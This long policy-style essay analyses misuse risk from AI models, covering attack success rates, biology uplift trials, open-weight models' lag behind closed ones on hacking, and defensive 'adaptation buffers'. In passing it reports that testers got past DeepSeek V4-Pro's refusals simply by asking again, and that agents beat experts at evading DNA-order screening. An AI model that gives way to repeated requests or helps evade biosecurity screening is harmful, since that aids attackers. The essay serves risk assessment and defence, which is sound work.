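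Automation also makes a low success rate more dangerous, because attackers can make more attempts. At 3.4% per attempt, an attacker who makes 20 attempts a year expects less than one success, while one who makes 2,000 expects about 69. If the model's success rate per step then improves from 90% to 95%, the second attacker expects nearly 390. These figures assume that police and defenders do not react. In practice they would, which is partly why the number of attempts never dominated Murray and colleagues' estimates.

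### Whether abilities themselves appear suddenly

In the discussion so far, models improve smoothly and only the harm jumps. There is a separate debate about whether models' abilities can themselves appear without warning.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their dozens of examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic through several tenfold increases in training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Some training and prompting techniques also worked only above a certain model size. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, for instance, helped only models with about 100 billion parameters or more.

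When performance on a task stays flat as models get larger, experts can wrongly suspect that the models' design is the problem. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with three times as many parameters and without that design change.

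The best-known reply is that the jump comes from the scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo pointed out in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that an addition problem is usually marked correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets all L digits right with probability of about p to the power L, though they acknowledged that digits are not really independent. A smooth rise in p then shows up as a sudden leap in the score, and the leap is sharper for longer answers.

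"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent leaps in ability come from the way tests are scored. When the paper re-scored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the leap became a steady improvement. When it kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the sums did better than chance. Across BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. The paper also produced apparent leaps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough score. Stanford HAI took the result to mean that the arrival of human-level AI will be foreseeable.

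Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They noted that strict scoring can make gradual gains look like a leap. But they also noted that leaps occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get entirely right, and that smoother measures had not let anyone predict when the leap would come. Schaeffer and colleagues would answer that multiple-choice marking is also harsh, since the model gets no credit for coming close to preferring the right option.

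The formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain away the jumps, p to the power L, also gives the chance of completing an attack of L steps when each step independently succeeds with probability p. Researchers marking arithmetic can give partial credit for three correct digits out of four, but an extortionist who completes 31 of 32 steps has not locked the company's files, and a pathogen that lacks one essential property does not spread. When real-world success is all-or-nothing, all-or-nothing scoring is the accurate measure, and the jump it shows is real even though the model's ability at each step has risen steadily.

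Some attacks do harm even when they only partly succeed, though. An intruder who gets halfway through a network may still steal data there or sell the access to someone else. Fraud does more harm with each victim. The more harm an attack can do through partial success, the more gradually that harm will rise as the model improves.

Tests of Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, fit this account. *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (2026), a sceptical commentary on AISI's results, observed that the model was broadly on trend for single hacking challenges and that the notable change was in chained attacks. It also calculated that a human expert would be cheaper, faster and more reliable at the prices of the time, which matters because attackers need an attack to be worth its cost as well as possible.

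Research since 2025 has not settled whether models' abilities jump suddenly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, mentions evidence that some jumps remain when researchers use continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in miniature models and likens them to those in the GPT series, but the extension to full-sized models is an analogy. The disagreement is partly about the word "emergent". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers apply it to an ability merely because nobody trained the model for it, however quickly the ability appeared. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The "safe now, dangerous later" position does not depend on sudden jumps in ability, because steps, attackers and working hours can each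 turn smooth progress into a steep rise in harm.

### Jumps in ability, in harm and in knowledge

A model's ability, the harm people do with it, and our knowledge of either can each jump without the others jumping too. The table of 32-step attacks shows harm jumping while ability improves steadily. Ability can also jump with little effect on harm, if the model becomes good at one stage of an attack but still can't complete another.

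Knowledge of what models can do jumps when a test improves, when someone finds a better way to use a model, or when attackers cause an incident. It can also jump because a test was too coarse to detect earlier progress. Suppose AISI gives each generation of models in the table ten attempts at the 32-step attack. Generation B succeeds 3.4% of the time, so there is about a 70% chance that the testers see no successes and report that the model cannot do it. For generation C, that chance falls to 12%. The testers would probably change their report from "cannot" to "can" in a single generation, even though the true success rate had been rising all along.

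Measurement scales can also give a distorted picture of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's time horizon tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, requires a much larger gain.

If sudden jumps in harm come from smooth underlying changes, testers could in principle foresee them by measuring the success rate of each step of an attack and multiplying the rates. This is the most useful implication of Schaeffer and colleagues' work for release decisions, but it requires very precise measurements. If the measured success rate is 95% per step, with a margin of error of two points, the chance of completing 32 steps could be anywhere from 10% to 38%. An agent needs nearly 98% per step to complete the attack half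 the time, and reliability that high is hard to measure. METR said in 2025 that it could not confidently estimate time horizons at success rates such as 95%. Ord points out that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of tasks models can do 99% of the time.

Estimates can also change between releases. In its May 2026 results, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview did much better than the one it had reported on before. AISI warned that notable gains in capability do not always require a new model. The developer of a closed model can respond by tightening its safeguards. But if an open model turns out to be like generation B, with an ability that testers had scored as zero, the people who downloaded it already have that ability and can add retries and better tools.

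## What could keep the growth of harm gradual

For a capable model to cause harm, someone has to want the harm, be able to run the model and carry out whatever parts of the attack the model cannot do. Each of these requirements may slow the growth of harm, and people who expect the effects of AI to be gradual usually have several such constraints in mind.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because developers have to turn better models into useful products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings and jobs around them. The essay places the main defences against misuse outside the model, in tools such as email filters, because a model can't determine from a request for a persuasive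 email whether a marketer or a fraudster sent it.

The comparison with electricity works better for common harms than for rare ones. A country's productivity depends on how fast the typical firm adopts a technology, and losses to fraud similarly depend on how fast the typical criminal does. But the risk of a catastrophe depends on the fastest and most capable attacker, who does not have to wait for others to adopt the technology.

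### Physical work and materials

A biological attack needs a laboratory, equipment and living material, whereas an attack on a computer network can take place entirely on computers. The physical steps limit a biological attack's chance of success, however good the model is at everything else.

Information can weaken this constraint a little. Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), an evidence review, reports that AI agents beat the median expert on a test of evading such screening.

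Automated laboratories could loosen this limit further. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. Its users need less skill than they would to do the experiments by hand. But people built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its chemicals and stepped in when equipment failed, and the demonstrations involved no living cells. Whoever runs such a laboratory could also see the work that users send to it.

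### Hands-on skill

Laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging whether they look healthy. If text cannot convey these skills, a model that writes better text will not remove the need for them.

Early studies did not test this, because they judged only written plans and answers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by RAND, a US research institute. RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a 2023 language model as well, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large). OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 also found only small gains that were not statistically significant.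 Both studies are now dated, since the models they tested are several generations old.

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time. These were closed models run without safety filters, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added during the trial. Participants worked on their own for four hours each weekday over eight weeks, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions on how to reach them.

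Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

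Other results from the trial indicate that this generation of models probably helped novices a little. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked, and 69% of them learned to grow human cells, against 55% of the internet group. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, which the team added after the trial, estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial makes a fivefold or tenfold gain on a single task unlikely.

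The reasons the models did not help more matter for predicting how much later ones will help. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that novices needed to see the work done. But some of the models' advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from a task in which participants had to join the right pieces of DNA. The trial had counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many of the 56 had requested extra pieces along with the right ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

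The success rate at the bench was therefore about 41%, not 20%. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 people would have finished the task if better advice had given them all a workable plan. That is probably an overestimate, because the people who worked out the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. A single later model can remove a step that stopped nearly half the group, while the rest of the work stays just as hard.

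Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that sceptics lump easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it, and how to carry out a whole protocol in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, but in their view the simplest routes to misuse do not require it. They and Rodriguez and colleagues write for SecureBio, which works on biological threats. The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the designers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet more than nine in ten novices in both groups failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, so inexperience delays an attacker by at least some months.

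### Biology on a screen and on paper

Models from the same generation helped much more when the work stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through, Claude Opus 4. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. The paper's headline figure, a 4.16-fold improvement (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Novices with models beat experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert scores. About 90% of the novices with models gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

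This trial was messier than the laboratory one. The 47 participants with technical backgrounds each worked either with or without models, usually on one task. Ten people from other fields alternated between the two conditions. On one long virology problem, the people with models did no better than those without (53% against 58%). Everyone had received the key scientific paper for it, so the team suspects that much of the models' usual value lies in finding such papers. The team also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

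Gupta and colleagues ran a third trial, at Amazon, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They asked 527 non-experts to write attack plans, using either a search engine or a new model that Amazon had not yet released. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an earlier plan. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this test. Biology showed the least uplift, although experts rated the model's teaching as expert-level or better in 19% of the biology cases they judged.

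Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would work. The paper does not name the model, so readers can't tell exactly which generation of models it tested. Amazon responded to the radiological finding with more safety training and an updated content filter, and in a second test the model no longer exceeded the limits, but publishing the weights would undo much of this protection.

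### How quickly the trials go out of date

By late 2026, the models tested in all three trials were no longer current, except possibly Amazon's. On written tests, open models have caught up with the models used in the laboratory and computer-based trials. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone scored 49% on a set of molecular biology questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on the same set, under somewhat different conditions, of 48.5% for the company's open-weight model Beam and 59.3% for Kimi K3. The median expert scores below 33%. It is unknown whether the newer scores mean more help in a laboratory, since high scores in 2025 did not lead to more help there.

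A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), reported that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between. If a trial showed that a closed model was more dangerous than its developer had thought, the developer could tighten the safeguards. The co-author acknowledges that this plan fails for irreversible releases, which include every open-weight release.

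The trials may also have missed the people who benefit most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and notice bad answers. The Active Site trial did not find that prior biology experience changed the benefit, but the researchers could check this on only one task, and almost all the participants were beginners. METR's post warns that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run. Graduate students could therefore still benefit more than the novices did.

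### Computing power and surrounding software

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, made the best-known argument about computing requirements in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and some commentators called for limits on open models. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects, he argued that an attacker would need the weights, the software that lets a model use tools, and enough computing power to run it. Lambert guessed that Mythos had about eight trillion parameters, against about one trillion for the largest open models then available. Running a model that size might take around 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, which far fewer people can manage than can download the weights. Lambert concluded that a release would give the best attackers better tools but would not be "handing a nuke to every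 teenager connected to the internet".

Lambert called these figures rough and accepted that cyber abuse might make releases above some level of capability "morally grey". Lambert also accepted that attacks on digital infrastructure are a more tangible risk than those people had feared from GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Cost is a weak barrier to well-funded attackers. Two weeks at Lambert's price of $10,000 a day would cost $140,000, which would stop most individuals but not a state or a successful ransomware gang. The price also falls as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. Reflection AI reports that Beam needs only a quarter to a third of the computing that many models of its class need to run, partly because only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters are active at a time. The same saving on a Mythos-level open model would cut Lambert's price to roughly $2,500 to $3,300 a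 day, but this is only an illustration because Reflection AI compared Beam with its peers, not with Mythos.

An attacker may also not have to cover the full cost alone. A cluster of 100 chips can serve many people at once, so a broker with 50 customers could cover $10,000 a day by charging each of them $200. Criminals already rent out ransomware in a similar way. A broker could also supply ready-to-use tools, so customers would need neither the hardware nor the knowledge to set it up. But brokers give police a single target, and their customers have to trust a criminal with their plans.

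Software is an even weaker barrier, since once one person has written it, everyone else can copy it. Models may also be able to write missing software themselves. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), AISI describes a test of whether coding agents can recreate specialised biology programs from limited public information. Some developers withhold such programs partly to prevent misuse, and AISI reasons that this would offer less protection if agents can rebuild them.

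Computing power limits how many attacks someone can run at once, even when they have enough to run one. This limit slows automated crime, which depends on volume, more than it slows a single well-funded operation.

### Slow criminals and well-equipped defenders

Security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks criminals are slower to change than many people fear. He points out in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that attackers have had AI capable of deceiving people for a few years without transforming their operations. He says reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft mostly describe AI improving existing tactics. Skilled attackers also have little reason to hurry, because they can already break into any organisation they want with older methods.

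Several years of slow adoption by criminals are good evidence about the models available in those years, but weak evidence about stronger ones. A model that does only scattered steps of an attack saves a criminal little work. A model that completes the whole attack is more useful, especially to people who could not attack before and have no old methods to fall back on.

Saxe also argues that defenders can use the same models. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their own code before releasing it. Their use of the models could do more to slow the growth of harm as models improve, because better models help both sides find flaws but only defenders can fix them. On this view, restricting models does harm because it takes tools from the people who would gain most from them.

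Defenders have to act on what they find, however. Saxe lists the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, including exposed administrator pages, logins protected only by a password and old software with known flaws. Organisations could have fixed most of these years ago without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption also applies to defenders, perhaps more strongly than to criminals. A hospital must check that an update will not disrupt patient care, while a criminal whose tool fails can try another target. In biology, physical work slows the defence as well as the attack, since vaccines take years.

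### The few people who want mass harm

Most people who could kill many others never try, and a better model does not obviously make them more likely to. The expected number of attackers is the number of people able to attack multiplied by the share of them who want to. If that share is one in a million and 10,000 people are able, the expected number of attackers is 0.01. If models raise the number of able people to ten million, it is ten. The rarity of bad intent keeps both figures low, but the expected number of attackers still grows a thousandfold.

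The share of people with violent aims who attempt an attack may not be fixed. Some probably give up because success looks hopeless, and a capable assistant could change that. But planning an attack takes months of sustained effort, which gives people time to lose interest and police time to notice.

There is little evidence about who has such aims, and closed developers are among the few who can collect it. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, reports that Anthropic identified and blocked five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Such research can have legitimate purposes, so the cases do not show that anyone meant harm. But they do involve trained people, whom the novice trials exclude. If the scientists had run an open model on their own computers, no developer would have seen their requests.

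### Which brakes weaken as models improve

Better models weaken the limits on harm that come from a lack of knowledge. They correct the advice that held novices back, write the tools that attackers lack and, once they can complete an attack, give criminals a reason to change their methods. Running a model of any given ability also tends to get cheaper. Better models do much less to remove the need for laboratory equipment, materials and practice at the bench, though automation may eventually reduce the practice that people need. The rarity of people who want mass harm does not depend directly on capability. Better models also help defenders, but only as fast as defenders can put the results to use.

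A limit on harm does not always make its growth gradual. Because few people intend harm, the total is much smaller, but it can grow just as steeply. A difficult physical step caps the harm, which can still rise steeply below that cap. Forecasters seem to expect the remaining limits to offset much of any gain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that they associated a future finding of fivefold uplift in a trial like Active Site's with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak, which is still a large increase for a risk of that kind.

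Cybercrime has fewer lasting constraints than biological attacks because it needs no laboratory and many people want to steal money. Whether its harm grows gradually depends mostly on computing costs, criminals' habits and how quickly defenders respond. Costs and habits will probably constrain it less as models improve, so gradual growth would then depend mainly on defenders.

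## How far open models trail closed ones, and what the delay is worth

Defenders have usually had notice of the abilities open-weight models will gain, which gives them time to prepare. Since AISI began tracking how well models can hack in 2023, the strongest models in its tests have always been closed, and open-weight models have reached the same level some months later. When testers see a dangerous ability in a closed model, they can therefore expect an open model to have it after a similar delay, without dependable safeguards.

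An open model's lag is the time between its release and the date a closed model first scored at least as well. This doesn't measure how far the best closed model has advanced since then. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by a developer who posts as yaroslavvb, reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index that combines several hard tests, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

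### AISI's two tests

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) was the institute's first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the open-weight model best at hacking when it was released.

The first test had 70 tasks, each needing one kind of skill, such as attacking a website, breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were within reach of a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 needed one to three years' experience in security, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt.

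The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and the testers counted how many steps it completed.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | June 2026 | April 2026 |
| Closest closed models on the narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
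| Result on the simulated network | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a full-length network run (Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85) | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost per narrow task, where both models always succeeded | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

AISI summed this up as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had found in unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2. But V4-Pro did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months older and was not the best at hacking even when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was more than seven months. The evidence that open models are catching up on such attacks comes only from GLM-5.2.

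GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The testers could not tell whether it lacked a hacking skill needed there or the ability to stay on course through a long task. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, takes the longer lag on the network as a sign that open models can look strong and still generalise less well than closed ones. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. They also have no active defenders or security tools, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms.

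Cost matters because an attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by making more attempts for the same money. For the price of one network run with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. Those figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. Safeguards hardly interfered. V4-Pro refused some tasks, mostly those that involved reverse-engineering programs, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

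### Why the estimates disagree

AISI found a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025, but the research group Epoch AI found a slightly longer one. Epoch measures general ability with an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with Epoch's earlier figure of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

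The four-month estimate is generous to open models. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times on random samples of the test scores, and it counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months. Epoch AI adds that the true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed companies do not always release their best models. Open models plausibly do worse on private tests because their developers tune them harder for the public ones.

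The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. It found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with the four-month lag AISI found. It found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older than GLM-5.2. According to FutureSearch, CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind on less public tests.

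The lag also depends on the task and the country. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of following furniture-assembly photos. In early December 2026, on an episode of the Interconnects podcast transcribed by radio.dk, Nathan Lambert estimated that Chinese open models were four to six months behind the best closed ones and that American open models were usually eight to nine months behind. Lambert had earlier argued, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), that a single number hides which abilities open models have matched. A forecast of cyber harm should use the lag in hacking ability, even if there is more data on the general lag.

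### A forecast from Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to the company, it was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) from start to finish by itself. If AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months held, an open model would be able to do the same between early August and early November. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and published its weights late that month, between four and five months after Mythos Preview. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits.

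The forecast therefore came true, near the early end of its range. According to SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months. Six months from April would be October, although the first company would have such a model before many did.

One success with a three-month window is weak evidence for the method, and AISI had warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that closed models made in April. That jump was unusually large. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Open models that stayed 4 to 7 months behind that trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level only between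 March and June 2027.

GLM-5.3 clearly gained the ability that had worried people, but it may not be as good at it as Mythos Preview was. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in late August gives late January to late February, before Mythos Preview. Counting back from October, when Epoch published the figure, gives mid-March to mid-April, which just includes Mythos Preview.

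The length of the warning also depends on how often a model must succeed before it counts as having an ability. Forkast reports that Kimi K3, the open-weight model that alarmed US officials in July, reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, against 28.5 for US frontier models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, a few months after closed models first did so. An attacker who can retry needs only one success, so a lag based on averages overstates the time defenders have.

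### Whether the lag will shrink or grow

How far open models trail closed ones depends partly on how Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open models, keep up. In the July reply to critics that Anthropic published, Amodei stressed distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He argued that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier, though not level with it. If he is right, US companies could lengthen the lag by stopping others from distilling their models or by keeping their best models from the public.

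Lambert doubts that distillation is the main cause. His August Interconnects post, *GLM-5.3*, explains that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it through much more post-training, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. Copying another model's answers cannot provide the practice tasks or the systems that run them at scale. Chinese developers may be buying some of those tasks from the data companies that supply American labs, though Lambert is unsure how much they buy.

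The history of Mythos Preview somewhat supports this view. Few outsiders could use the model, so they had little chance to copy its outputs, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in under five months. Z.ai could still have learned from other strong models that anyone could pay to use.

Lambert thinks the largest factor is probably the time between finishing a model and releasing it. He guesses that Z.ai takes days, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely have much better models in-house. The lag between release dates is therefore shorter than the actual lag between the companies. If US companies spent longer on testing, the measured lag would shrink even if open models had not improved. Defenders would then get less notice, unless the companies told them about dangerous abilities before release.

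Closed companies may also be speeding up. In November 2026 METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speedup probably comes from AI helping with the research.

A speedup in closed models doesn't affect the measured lag until open models reach the level closed models had when the speedup began. Suppose that closed models double their pace in January while open models, five months behind, continue at the old pace. The measured lag stays at five months for the first five months, then grows by half a month every month and reaches eight and a half months at the end of the year.

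If closed and open developers both double their pace and the gap in ability stays the same, the lag halves from five months to two and a half. Defenders then get less time, but AI companies' customers may still take as long to install an update.

Lambert (2026), in *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, gives an economic reason to expect a wider gap over the next five to ten years. He argues that people who depend on coding agents will keep paying a large premium for the best model, and that closed companies can invest that money in data, talent and computing. He also expects these companies to offer their best models through open interfaces later than in their own products, partly to prevent distillation. Two months later, in August, he was puzzled that American companies still could not widen their lead despite having far more resources.

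### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from malicious people by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

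Toner bases her objection on the difference between two aims. A government that wants to follow the most advanced models can watch the few companies with enormous computing clusters. A government that wants to keep a fixed ability away from terrorists, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, has a harder job each year because the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. Toner estimates that a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land.

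Open-source advocates often stop at showing that restriction fails, which Toner thinks is a mistake because the danger remains. She would use the buffer to build defences, many of which need no AI. For cybersecurity, she suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure change their practices, building the best models into widely used security tools and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had earlier urged governments and companies to work on adaptation as well as on changing what models can do.

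A buffer gets longer if dangerous abilities spread later or if people see them coming earlier. Toner therefore supports delaying open releases, along with better forecasting and tests of how much models help people do harm. She rejects only the aim of stopping the spread permanently. On this view, delaying an open release by a year and building defences during that year are complementary.

Toner admits that the strategy may fail. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. Critical infrastructure may also be too hard to overhaul in the time available.

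### What Project Glasswing bought

Anthropic put this strategy into practice when it released Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, it gave organisations that defend important software access to the model and up to $100 million in credits to run it. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar model.

Public records show a similar surge. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new classes of flaw.

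It is hard to know how much of the surge came from the model and how much from the money. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models can already recognise several of the flaws Anthropic chose to showcase. In curl, which is heavily checked and had already been through several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That still saves people a great deal of time, which is scarce during a buffer.

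Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on the security firm VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of those found by AI. The ledger marked 217 as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of those may have been fixed without a change to the ledger, but with only about one in 23 marked as fixed, it seems that fixing flaws, not finding them, limited what defenders gained.

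Fixes take time to reach users, and attackers can study them in the meantime. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that GLM-5.3 could attack the current version of Firefox, for about $1,000 a time, by using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Defenders who publish a fix early in the buffer give users months to install it, but once the buffer ends, attackers may use a newly published fix to exploit the flaw before users install it.

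Restricting Mythos Preview was still delaying open access to similar capabilities in June, and it continued to do so for about two more months. The best open model in June was GLM-5.2, which both AISI and CAISI rated level with closed models from February or earlier. Some critics thought the restriction was already pointless by then. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that freely available models had closed the gap. That same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

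### Patches and vaccines

A short delay before open models catch up is useful for software security because the flaws already exist. Defenders can search for them just as attackers would, then copy each fix with almost no effort. A short delay helps less against new viruses, because nobody can search for a virus that an attacker has not yet made, and a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to millions of people.

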